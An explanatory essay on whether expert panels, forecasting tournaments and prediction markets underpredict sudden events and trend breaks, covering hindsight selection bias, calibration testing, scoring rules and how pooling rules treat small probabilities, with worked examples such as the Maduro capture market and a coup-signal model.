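# Do Expert and Crowd Forecasts Underpredict Sudden Change?

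## What a crowd forecast and a discontinuity are

A crowd forecast combines the forecasts of several people, who may be experts, skilled amateurs or traders staking money. Pooling can help because people have different evidence and their individual errors partly cancel, as Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Crowd Prediction Systems*. A discontinuity is an abrupt change, such as a coup, a bank panic, a pandemic or a leap in some technology. Critics of forecasting often argue that crowd forecasts miss discontinuities because most people expect things to stay as they are, so a pool of them will too.

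A case from January 2026 looks like good evidence for the critics. Early on 3 January, President Trump announced that the United States had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Fortune (2026) reported that the odds of his capture by 31 January had been as low as 5.5% on Polymarket, a platform where people bet on real-world events, and that the odds of his leaving office before February had been 7% on its rival Kalshi. Polymarket's odds that he would lose power had been in the low single digits for weeks. They began to climb only shortly before 10pm Eastern time on the evening before the announcement (Axios, *Someone made a huge profit predicting Maduro's capture. Here's what happened*, 2026).

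We can learn very little about how good the crowd was from this case alone. An event with a true chance of 7% happens about one time in fourteen, so a perfect forecaster with fourteen such questions should expect the event to happen in one of them. The Maduro question also drew attention because the event happened, and any question picked for that reason will make the crowd's forecast look too low, however good the crowd is. A fair comparison needs all the questions on which the crowd gave 5 to 8%, including the many where the event didn't happen.

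The raid was so secret that even top members of Congress had no warning, according to Fortune. Someone who followed only the public news could reasonably have put the chance at 7% while someone inside the operation put it near 100%, and neither would have made a mistake. At 9:58pm on 2 January, with the contract at about 8 cents on the dollar, a newly created account placed the last of 13 bets on Venezuela. The account turned roughly $34,000 into nearly $410,000, as Wealth Professional reported in *A trader's US$410,000 Maduro bet win*. A US Army soldier accused of using confidential information to win $400,000 on Maduro's removal was due to go on trial on 7 December 2026, according to Cohen (2026), in *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster*. If the forecast had a fault, it was probably that the crowd lacked information, and doubling every 7% forecast would not have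 fixed that.

Military questions may be special in this respect. In *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets*, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that 52% of longshot bets on military and defence events won, against 25% of longshot bets on politics generally. Both rates are very high for long shots. But the study counted bets, not events, so many late bets on a handful of raids could produce the military figure.

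### Five kinds of crowd forecast

Atanasov and colleagues divide crowd forecasting into two main systems. In a prediction poll, organisers ask each participant for a probability, score the answers once the outcome is known, and combine the probabilities statistically. In a prediction market, people trade contracts, and the market price serves as the combined forecast. Expert panels, forecasting tournaments and open platforms are all prediction polls or close to it, and differ mostly in who takes part.

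An expert panel consists of people chosen for their knowledge of the subject. The organiser usually reports the median or mean of their answers, sometimes with the spread. However, Atanasov and colleagues, summarising earlier work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, note that education, professional experience and eminence have surprisingly little relation to forecasting accuracy.

A tournament instead selects forecasters by their results. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a contest in which thousands of volunteers forecast geopolitical questions over four seasons of about nine months each. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, took the top 2% of its forecasters each season, named them superforecasters and grouped them into teams. The crowd's forecast is a probability for a precisely worded question. It changes as members revise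 their views, and the pooling rule may give extra weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. Atanasov and colleagues found that in the last season small elite crowds beat ordinary crowds about three times their size, while markets and polls roughly tied. These results concern average accuracy over all the questions, and a crowd can have very good average accuracy but forecast rare events poorly, because rare events decide few of the scores.

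Anyone can forecast on an open platform. Metaculus, the best known, reports a "community prediction", which for a yes-or-no question is a single percentage, typically the median. One question, clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, had a deadline at the end of June 2025. The problems are famous unsolved ones in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. The 73 people who answered had a median forecast of 1.0% and a mean of 2.8%, so the crowd's forecast depends on whether the median or the mean is used.

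For a question about a date, the platform reports a central date with a range around it, and the central date alone can mislead. The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), about a Millennium problem, had a median of December 2033 and an upper quartile of June 2046. The 14 forecasters together gave a 39.3% chance to a date before 2030, but someone who had read only "2033" might have called a solution in 2029 a failure of the forecast.

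A prediction market's forecast is the price of a contract that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of $0.30 corresponds to a probability of approximately 30%. This approximation can be poor when the price is low. In 2025 people staked about $3.3 million on Polymarket on whether Jesus Christ would return that year, and betting against it earned 5.5%, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026). That gain implies a price of about 95 cents for "No" and 5 cents for "Yes", but almost nobody believes that the true chance was one in twenty. Part of the gap is payment for locking money up for a year, and part is presumably enthusiasm. The 5% price was far too high in this case, while in the Maduro case a similar price preceded the event by weeks.

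A consensus forecast from economists, by contrast, is usually the average of their point forecasts of a quantity, such as 1.8% growth in next year's output. It does not include a probability. If a recession follows, we can calculate how many percentage points the consensus was off by, but we can't tell from it whether the economists thought a recession had a 5% chance or a 30% chance. To judge whether they underpredicted the recession, we need either the probabilities they stated or the ranges they put around the central figure.

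### Sudden events and trend breaks

The word "discontinuity" covers two things that need different tests. A sudden event, such as the fall of a government, either happens or doesn't, and is rare in any one period. A trend break is a jump in a measured quantity far beyond what its past rate of change implied. Forecasters give a probability for a sudden event and usually a number or a range for a trend break.

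One can measure the size of a trend break in years of progress. The research group AI Impacts set out the method in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Take the size of the jump, divide it by the previous yearly rate, and subtract the years that actually went by:

discontinuity in years = (new value − last value) ÷ previous yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose a quantity had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention has since raised it to 800. The 200-unit increase equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For quantities that grow by a steady percentage, the same calculation uses doublings. If something had doubled every two years and then rises eightfold in one year, it has made three doublings, or six years of progress, in one year, so the discontinuity is five years.

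AI Impacts counts a jump of ten years or more as substantial and one of a hundred years or more as large. It separately classes a jump as "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) estimates that the first nuclear weapons were a jump of about seven thousand years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. The measure subtracts elapsed time, so if nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of expected progress arrives at once, the size of the jump is zero.

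A steep but steady trend contains no break, however dramatic its results. The rating of the best chess program rose from well below the strongest human players to far above them, and AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. Extending a line through the early ratings would have predicted the later ones fairly well. But a steady trend can still produce a sudden event when it crosses a threshold people care about, such as the level of the world champion. A crowd that misses such a crossing has failed to extrapolate, which is a more ordinary mistake than failing to foresee a break.

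A discontinuity sometimes comes with a faster trend. In 1956 the British jet Fairey Delta 2 set an airspeed record that was a jump equal to 19 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the record then grew by 129 miles per hour a year instead of 16. Measured against the old rate, each later year would count as about eight years of progress, and every new record would look like a surprise. AI Impacts therefore keeps the old trend after one jump but starts a new one after two in a row, at the third point of the faster run.

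This leaves room for judgement about which curve to fit. Records for the tonnage of Royal Navy battleships between 1637 and 1876 contain eleven jumps of ten years or more if one assumes linear or exponential growth, but none if one fits a hyperbola, a curve whose percentage growth keeps rising. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, which distinguishes discontinuous progress in AI from progress that is fast and continuous, notes that world economic output over the last ten thousand years also fits a hyperbolic pattern. Whether a forecaster "missed a discontinuity" in a trend can thus depend on which curve one thinks the forecaster should have used.

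### Base rate and calibration

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened, per year or per case, and the two figures can differ greatly. AI Impacts looked at 38 technological trends and found at least one large, robust jump in 32% of them, but the rate for each trend was only about 0.1% per year. A forecast of whether a particular technology will see such a jump next year should therefore start at around 0.1%, and probably go lower, because the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

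Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a crowd gave 5% on each of 200 questions and about 10 of the events happened, it was well calibrated at that level. If 20 happened, it underpredicted, and if 3 did, it overpredicted. (Chance alone also shifts these counts, and formal tests allow for that.) An average calibration figure doesn't help much with rare events. Manifold says, on its page for *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, that forecasts on its play-money market are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. An error of 4 points hardly matters at 50%, but at 2% it could mean that the true chance is 6%, three times the forecast.

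Some questions come up too rarely for anyone to check how well calibrated the forecasts are. In May 2025 the cardinals elected Robert Prevost as Pope Leo XIV, though Polymarket and Kalshi had both put his chances at between 1 and 2%. Eric Zitzewitz, an economist at Dartmouth College, told CNN (2025) that he would expect papal markets to be among the least well calibrated, because they get "a data point every decade or two". The election forecaster Nate Silver, who consults for Polymarket, partly defends the traders in *Why didn't anyone predict the American pope?* He writes that outcomes with a 1 or 2% chance do sometimes happen, especially when there are dozens of plausible candidates. The two favourites had at most roughly 30% each when the conclave began, which left at least 40% for everybody else, so a surprise of some sort was not unlikely. Still, Silver thinks that people with so little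 information should have spread their bets more widely. The traders had a precedent in Pope Francis, who was a 55-to-1 outsider in 2013.

### Three claims inside one charge

The complaint that crowds miss sudden change runs together three claims, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

One form of underprediction is giving sudden events probabilities that are too low. A plausible mechanism is that predicting no change usually scores well. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere observes that this strategy "might do well, until it doesn't", and gives the example of a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic each year. Any given decade in that world has about an 82% chance of passing without one. After most decades, the person who said 0% every year has a slightly better score than the person who correctly said 2%. A contest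 that picks its best forecasters over a few short seasons may therefore reward the habit of always predicting no change. In the bet on Christ's return, however, the crowd's small probability was too large, so markets and polls may well err in opposite directions.

A separate claim is that pooling itself lowers the probabilities. Suppose nine people give an event 1% and a tenth, who has studied it, gives 30%. The mean is 3.9% and the median is 1%, so a platform that publishes the median leaves out the tenth person's view. That is a loss only if people like the tenth tend to be right. The 73 forecasts on the Millennium question do not settle this, because no AI had solved one of the problems by July 2025 and neither 1.0% nor 2.8% looks bad in hindsight. Individual forecasts might be too low without pooling making them worse, or they might be too high on average, in which case a rule that lowers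 the pooled number would improve it.

The last claim is that crowds update too slowly once signs of change appear. In late November 2024, Syrian rebels took most of Aleppo in about two days. Wolinsky's *Betting on Assad's Fall* reports that the Polymarket price for Bashar al-Assad's fall by the end of the year rose only from 3.5 cents to 4.8 before jumping to 34 cents the next afternoon. Wolinsky had publicly recommended the bet and presents it as a success, so the account is probably favorable. A firmer number comes from the Metaculus question *Will Bashar al-Assad be President of Syria on December 31, 2024?* (2024), where 29 forecasters on 5 and 6 December put the chance that he would still be president at 70%, though he was out by 8 December.

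A crowd forecast may lag because it includes old forecasts, even if everyone who recently looked at the question updated sensibly. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with an AI model, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 150-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the central Metaculus estimate for a solution had been 2035 only days earlier. In July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, cautions that many forecasters on the platform do not keep their numbers current, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still far from 2026. Crowds can also move quickly. Within about a week of the proof, a real-money market raised its probability that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would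 be resolved before 2028 from 5% to above 50%, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

These claims need separate tests. Testing whether the probabilities are too low requires comparing many forecasts of rare events with what happened, including the cases where nothing did. Testing the effect of pooling requires combining the same individual forecasts by different rules. Slowness can be tested only by comparing dated forecasts with dated news. The remedies differ too. If crowds are merely slow, a 3% forecast from a quiet month needs no correction, but a forecast still at 5% two days after a major city has fallen is suspect.

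## How to test whether forecasts of rare events are too low

Even a perfect forecaster would fail the usual check, which is to list the great surprises of recent years and look up what the forecasts had been. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. If the public looks at forecasts only after a catastrophe, the best strategy is to always predict one, and honest forecasters look incompetent.

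### Why perfect forecasts look too low in hindsight

Suppose a quantity is the sum of two independent parts, one that a good forecaster can foresee and one that nobody can. Each part follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 0.5, so the outcome has mean 0 and variance 1. The best possible forecast is the foreseeable part, because the unforeseeable part averages zero.

Now pick out the cases where the outcome was 3, which is three standard deviations above the mean. An outcome that large usually needs a push from both parts, and since the parts have equal variance they contribute equally on average. The best forecast in those cases therefore averaged 1.5. Lerch and colleagues give the general rule, in which σ² is the variance of the unforeseeable part and the total variance is 1:

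average best forecast, given an outcome y = (1 − σ²) × y

With σ² = 0.5 and y = 3, the average forecast is 1.5. Individual forecasts vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the best forecast reaches 3 in only about one such case in 740. A critic looking at these cases would conclude that the forecaster predicts only half the size of every shock.

Among all the cases in which the forecaster said 1.5, the average outcome is 1.5. About 1.7% of the outcomes are 3 or more, and about 1.7% are 0 or less. The forecaster made no mistake, and the apparent bias came entirely from selecting cases by their outcome. People acting on a forecast know the forecast but not the outcome, so the test should look at cases with the same forecast.

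A forecaster who gives a correct range can still fail the hindsight check. In this example, the correct 90% range is the forecast plus or minus 1.16. It contains 90% of all outcomes, but when the outcome is 3, the range is too low to include it three quarters of the time.

Lerch and colleagues also showed that the hindsight check can reward bad forecasting. They simulated 10,000 outcomes in which the unforeseeable part made up two thirds of the variance, and compared the perfect forecaster with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to every perfect forecast. Over all cases, the perfect forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the perfect forecaster's error was 2.12 and the extremist's was only 1.61. When the unforeseeable part was small, the check ranked the two correctly. So the hindsight check misleads most where events are hardest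 to foresee, and those are the events people tend to call sudden.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) describes the same incentive in public life. Someone who predicts a financial crisis every year loses nothing while the economy does well, and gets interviews and book sales when a crisis comes. An honest forecaster can fare much worse. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for failing to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) reports that seismologists' calculations for the days before the earthquake put the chance of a strong shock in the area at around one in a thousand. We can't tell from the earthquake alone whether that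 estimate was right.

### Sorting by forecast instead of by outcome

The fair test is to fix a list of questions before anyone knows the answers, wait until all of them have come due, group them by forecast, and compare each group's forecast with the share of its events that happened.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated crowd gives a 2% chance to each of 900 events and a 30% chance to each of another 100. About 18 of the 900 and 30 of the 100 will happen, 48 in all. The average forecast for those 48 will be under 20%, and a journalist who wrote about only them could truthfully report that the crowd had considered more than a third of them very unlikely. Grouping all 1,000 events by forecast instead shows that about 2% of the first group and 30% of the second happened, which matches the forecasts.

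A recent dispute about weather forecasting shows how much the method of selection matters. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three AI weather models with HRES, the physics-based model of the European weather centre, on record heat, cold and wind in 2022. When they counted only the places and times where a record occurred, HRES generally had the smallest errors. When they used a score that also counts false alarms, HRES did much worse than the AI models at longer lead times. For heat, HRES forecast records about 1.5 times as often as they happened, and 65% of those forecasts were false alarms. The AI model Aurora forecast them only 0.38 times as often as they happened. It missed 73% of the records, but only 29% of its record forecasts were false alarms. (The score that counts false alarms has its own tilt, because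 a false alarm can cost three times as much as a miss of the same size.)

The AI models forecast too few records, partly because their developers train them to keep the average error small. This pushes their forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes, which seldom reaches a record. The same thing happens in the two-part example, where outcomes exceed 2 in 2.3% of cases but the best forecasts do so in only 0.23%. For forecasts of a quantity, the test therefore has to use the forecasters' ranges. If more than 5% of outcomes land above the top of the 90% ranges, and the sample is large enough to rule out luck, the tops of the ranges are too low.

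### Which questions belong on the list

A bad list of questions can spoil the test even when the sorting is right. A common mistake is to collect closed questions before all the deadlines have passed. A question such as "Will X happen by 2030?" closes early only if X happens, so a list collected before 2030 includes the early yeses but leaves out the noes that will arrive in 2030. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a perfect forecaster for 100,000 events and found that the forecasts looked too low at every collection date except the last, when all the deadlines had passed.

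Lehmann then measured the effect in Metaculus data from August 2024, which covered 2,018 events. Only 35 of them had deadlines still to come, such as whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the observed frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. At a forecast of 2%, that shift would make a well-calibrated crowd seem to underpredict badly. Counting only questions whose deadline has passed, whichever way they came out, avoids this problem, and Metaculus does so in its public track record.

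Long deadlines cause a related confusion. In 2008 the US Geological Survey put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 in the Ridgecrest area of California at under 10% over 30 years, and a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck there in 2019. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance over 30 years is about a 3.8% chance over the first 11. Lehmann recommends asking forecasters for a probability for each year, so that people can check the forecasts before the full period ends.

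Questions written after the event are worse still. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) looks at test questions generated from old news reports. News mostly covers what happened, so the questions lean towards events that occurred. Many are also too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. One was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. "Did anyone forecast that this bank would fail that week?" has the same defect.

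The best-known forecasting record, from the IARPA tournaments, contains few rare events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the organisers deliberately chose questions about events their experts thought 10% to 90% likely. The superforecasters' success is therefore weak evidence that their 1% forecasts are accurate. Tetlock and colleagues, who were responding to an attack by Nassim Taleb and others, concede that nobody has tested whether the program's selection and training help with such events. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) replied in *The Probability Conflation* that tournaments are incompatible with the methods for assessing extreme risks, such as extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates how large the rarest outcomes can get. The two sides differ little on calibration for rare events, since neither has the data to measure it.

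### The recalibration formula

Groups of forecasts give a rough picture, and a formula with two numbers can summarise it:

logit(true frequency) = a + b × logit(forecast)

Here logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 2% has −3.89, and 98% has +3.89. The statistician David Cox proposed the method in 1958, and it is still the most prominent way to correct medical risk scores, according to *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*. An analyst uses logistic regression to find the a and b that best fit past forecasts and their outcomes. Perfectly calibrated forecasts have a = 0 and b = 1.

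The intercept, a, changes the odds by the same factor at every forecast level. If a = 0.7 and b = 1, the crowd has underpredicted at every level. The true odds are about double the stated ones, so events forecast at 2% happen 3.9% of the time and events forecast at 50% happen 67% of the time.

The recalibration slope, b, stretches or shrinks the forecasts around 50%. With a = 0 and b = 0.8, a forecast of 2% becomes 4.3% and a forecast of 98% becomes 95.7%, so the crowd was too confident at both ends. With a = 0 and b = 1.5, a forecast of 2% becomes only 0.3%, so the crowd gave rare events too much chance. Forecasters call a crowd with a slope above 1 "underconfident", which can be misread as meaning that it gives rare events too little chance.

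Whether a forecast is too low depends on both a and b, so it has to be checked by putting that forecast into the formula. With a = 0.7 and b = 1.2, a forecast of 20% corresponds to about 28%, while a forecast of 2% corresponds to 1.9% and needs no correction.

The fit may also include few or no very small probabilities. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) estimated a slope of 1.73 for political contracts on Kalshi a month or more before they closed, but left out every trade below 5 cents or above 95. Applying that slope to a price of 1 cent assumes the line continues straight beyond the data. If there are enough forecasts at the lowest probabilities, it probably makes sense to check how often those events happened too.

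### How many questions it takes

Suppose a crowd says 2% and a critic thinks the truth is 4%. By the usual convention, a test should raise a false accusation against a calibrated crowd at most 5% of the time (counting errors in both directions) and should catch a real error of this size 80% of the time. With p₀ for the stated probability and p₁ for the true one, the number of independent questions needed is approximately

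n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

For 2% and 4% the bracket is 0.274 + 0.165 = 0.439. Its square is 0.193, and dividing by 0.0004 gives about 480. A calibrated crowd would see about 10 events in 480 such questions, and the critic would expect 19. The crowd fails the test if there are 16 or more. The same calculation for other forecasts that are half the true frequency gives:

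| Stated forecast | True frequency | Independent questions needed | Events if the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 36 | 7 |
| 5% | 10% | 185 | 9 |
| 2% | 4% | 480 | 10 |
| 1% | 2% | 980 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9,900 | 10 |

As the last column shows, detecting that a crowd's small probabilities should be twice as high takes enough questions for the forecasts to add up to around ten expected events. Detecting smaller errors takes far more questions, about 1,750 to tell a true 3% from a stated 2%. Asking 480 questions about a single country's yearly coup risk would take 480 years, which is why Tetlock and colleagues report the objection that we may need centuries to learn who is well calibrated on such events. Yearly forecasts for 160 countries would supply 480 questions in three years.

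A single surprise is weak evidence that forecasts are too low, even when it was not picked in hindsight. If a person starts with even odds that an event's true chance is 2% or 4%, and the event happens, the odds should move to 2 to 1 in favour of 4%, because the event is twice as likely at that chance. About 34 similar questions on which nothing happens would bring the odds back to even.

Often nobody can tell yet whether forecasts of rare events are too low. Serafini and colleagues worked through a comparison of two earthquake forecasts for 10,000 areas, one giving each area a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and the other a third of that. Their test favours the higher forecast if more than 12 areas have an earthquake and the lower if fewer than 2 do. Anything in between is inconclusive. If 0.1% were exactly right, 10 areas would have an earthquake on average, and the count would exceed 12 only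 about a fifth of the time.

All these figures assume that the questions are independent, but real questions often aren't. If a war breaks out, the questions about a border closing, an airline suspending flights and a currency falling may all resolve yes. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each linked group and r is the correlation between outcomes within it. If 480 questions come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, they carry about as much information as 130 independent questions. Repeated forecasts on the same question add even less, since they all share one outcome. Le's data cover 353 million trades, but the margins of error that allow for links between contracts on the same event are about 50 times as wide as those that treat each trade as independent. Margins shrink with the square root of the sample, so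 2,500 trades carry roughly as much information as one independent trade would.

### Why "nothing will happen" scores well

The blog Astral Codex Ten has a fable about a queen who appoints experts to watch a volcano. Some of them study the lava and occasionally report that it looks odd. The others secretly consult a rock with the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING" on it. The message is true almost every day, and the experts who rely on it never raise a false alarm.

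Contests can also reward forecasters who always say that nothing will happen, as in Sempere's example of a 2% yearly pandemic risk. Under either of the common scoring rules, a forecaster who says 0% stays ahead of one who says 2% until the first pandemic, and there is a slightly better than even chance that none comes in 34 years. The size of the 0% forecaster's penalty when one does come depends on the rule.

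The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The logarithmic score, written here as a penalty, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores, and both are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

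| Forecast each year | Brier, quiet year | Brier, pandemic year | Logarithmic, quiet year | Logarithmic, pandemic year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.960 | 0.020 | 3.91 |

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who gives a pandemic a 2% chance each year scores 0.0004 worse than someone who says 0% in each quiet year and 0.0396 better in a pandemic year, so one pandemic makes up for 99 quiet years. Sempere writes that by the time the pandemic comes, those who said 2% will have the poorer track record. That is true until the pandemic is scored, which reverses the order unless more than 99 quiet years came before it. But the expected difference is small. An error raises the expected score by its square, so saying 0% when the true chance is 2% adds 0.0004 per question, while saying 55% on the toss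 of a fair coin adds 0.0025.

The Brier score also favours a forecast that is too low over one that is too high by a larger amount. Serafini and colleagues note that a forecast of 0% beats any forecast of more than twice the true risk. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) gives the example of an event with a true chance of 10%, for which a forecast of 0% beats one of 25%. Jewson thinks this is plainly wrong and wants meteorologists to abandon the score. But the objection rests on an intuition about which forecast is better, and someone harmed by every false alarm might well prefer the 0%.

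The logarithmic score gives far more weight to errors on small probabilities than the Brier score does. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for saying 0.1% when the true probability is 2% is about eight times the penalty for saying 55% on a fair coin. Under the Brier score, it is about a seventh as large. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) therefore recommends the logarithmic score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. However, a few events can decide a whole contest under this score, and a single 0% forecast for an event that happens ruins a record permanently. The logarithmic score also doesn't shorten the wait for evidence, since a person who says 0.1% still leads a person who says 2% until the first pandemic.

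Some incentives push the other way. On a question with a distant deadline, a high forecast can be rewarded early if the event happens, while a low one is rewarded only when the deadline passes. Lehmann notes that impatient forecasters may therefore put their near-term probabilities too high. In a contest where only first place matters, forecasters can also do better by gambling than by giving calibrated forecasts. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who in 2023 picks a winner for the 2024 US presidential election and makes every other forecast about 2025 fit that guess. This fails completely half the time, but it is much more likely to come first than honest 50% forecasts.

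### When someone says that nobody saw it coming

Saying that forecasts of rare events were too low can mean that the probabilities were too low or that nobody raised an alarm. These are separate complaints, because the probability that should trigger an alarm depends on how much harm a miss or a false alarm would do. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with approximate figures for a superforecaster, who can catch half of all events while raising false alarms in 16% of the cases where nothing happens. If the same skill carried over to events with a 2% base rate, 1,000 cases would produce 10 correct alarms and about 157 false ones. That ratio could be quite acceptable for pandemics but far too high for minor border clashes. For an event as harmful as a pandemic, even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 2% may justify expensive precautions.

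A short checklist for any such claim:

1. Find out who picked the event, and when. If someone picked it because it happened, it says nothing about whether the crowd's forecasts are too low.
2. Look up the actual probability and the period it covered. "Nobody expected it" can describe a forecast of 0.1% or of 15%, and a 30-year risk is not a yearly one.
3. Collect the other questions with about the same forecast, including the dull ones, and drop any whose deadline has not passed.
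4. Add up the forecasts. If they come to two or three events, one extra event proves very little.
5. Count separate causes, not questions. Six yeses from one war are closer to one surprise than to six.
6. Check what else the people who did see it coming had predicted. After 2008 the press celebrated economists who had foreseen the crisis, and anyone who warns of a crash every year will eventually be among them.
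7. Ask whether public information would have justified a higher number at the time. In the case of the Maduro raid it probably would not have.

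## What pooling does to small probabilities

The choice of pooling rule matters little when all the forecasts are about 50%. When the forecasts are near zero, the common rules give probabilities that differ severalfold, and all of them can understate the risk if several forecasters have noticed different warning signs.

### One dissenter among ten

In the earlier example, nine forecasters say 1% and a tenth says 30%. The mean, which statisticians call the linear pool, is 3.9%, and the median is 1%. The median would still be 1% if the tenth forecaster had said 99%.

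The geometric mean of odds requires converting each probability to odds, so 1% becomes 1 to 99, or 0.0101, and 30% becomes 3 to 7, or 0.429. Multiplying the ten odds together and taking the tenth root gives 0.0147, which is a probability of 1.4%. Averaging the ten logits and converting back gives the same answer.

Trimming means leaving out some forecasts before averaging. Without the highest and lowest forecasts, the mean falls to 1%. Removing the four most central forecasts instead leaves five people at 1% and one at 30%, with a mean of 5.8%. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, describe both kinds of trimming for forecasts of quantities, where cutting the outer forecasts narrows the pooled range and cutting the inner ones widens it.

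Extremizing pushes the pooled probability further from a reference point to account for forecasters holding different pieces of evidence. The usual formula takes 50% as the reference point and multiplies the logit by a factor above 1. This is the recalibration formula with a = 0 and b equal to the factor. A factor of 1.5 turns the mean of 3.9% into 0.8%, which is lower than the median.

| Pooling rule | One of ten says 30%, the rest 1% | Four of ten say 30%, the rest 1% |
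|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.9% | 12.6% |
| Median | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 1.0% | 11.9% |
| Mean without the middle four | 5.8% | 15.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Mean, extremized from 50% by 1.5 | 0.8% | 5.2% |

Dissenters don't affect the median until they make up half of the group. Ordinary trimming removes the effect of one dissenter but not of four. A single dissenter shifts the geometric mean of odds slightly and the mean more.

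The best answer depends on why the tenth person disagrees. Let q be the chance that this person knows something the others have missed and 30% is right. Otherwise, 1% is right. The best forecast is then 1% plus q times 29 percentage points. The mean corresponds to q = 10%, as if all ten were equally likely to be the one with the right view. The geometric mean of odds corresponds to q = 1.5%, and the median to q = 0. On a question that thousands of people follow, a lone 30% is probably a slip or a misreading. On an obscure question, the dissenter may be the only person who has followed the country, and then even the mean could be too low.

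Mistakes also affect the rules differently. If nine people say 1% and one types 90% by accident, the mean jumps to 9.9%, while the geometric mean of odds rises only to 2%. But the geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to forecasts near zero. If the tenth person types 0.001% instead, the result falls from 1% to 0.5%, and one forecast of exactly 0% makes it zero, whatever the others say.

Past comparisons of the mean and the median don't settle much about pooling small probabilities. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) review more than fifty years of work and find little consensus on which is better. Some studies favour the mean, others favour the median, and one found no significant difference. Those studies concern forecasts of quantities, such as economic growth, where people can err in either direction. Someone forecasting a 1% event can be too low by at most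 one percentage point but too high by up to 99, so a wild forecast nearly always pulls the mean up.

### Three analysts who each see a different sign

Pooling can do more damage when each forecaster knows something different than when a lone dissenter knows more than the rest, or thinks so. Suppose that coups in some type of country have a base rate of 2% a year, and that three analysts each watch for a different sign: a purge of generals, late pay for soldiers, or officials sending money abroad. Each sign appears in half of the years with a coup and a tenth of the years without one, so seeing it multiplies the odds of a coup by 5.

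This year all three signs appear. Odds of 2 to 98 become 10 to 98, so each analyst correctly forecasts 9.3%. Because the three forecasts are identical, pooling them by mean, median or geometric mean of odds also gives 9.3%. But someone who had seen all three signs would multiply the odds by 5 three times, reaching 250 to 98, or about 72%.

In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, Satopää describes two doctors, one who sees only a patient's scan and one who sees only a blood test. Each puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 90%. Someone who had seen both results would be more confident than either doctor, but any rule whose answer always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts must return 90%. Satopää proves that rules that stay strictly inside that range whenever forecasters disagree practically never use all the information in calibrated forecasts.

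Extremizing away from 50% makes the coup forecast worse. A factor of 1.5 lowers it from 9.3% to 3.2%, and a factor of 3 lowers it to 0.1%. The evidence has moved every analyst up from 2%, so the correction should push the forecast further up from 2%:

logit(adjusted) = logit(base rate) + d × [logit(pooled) − logit(base rate)]

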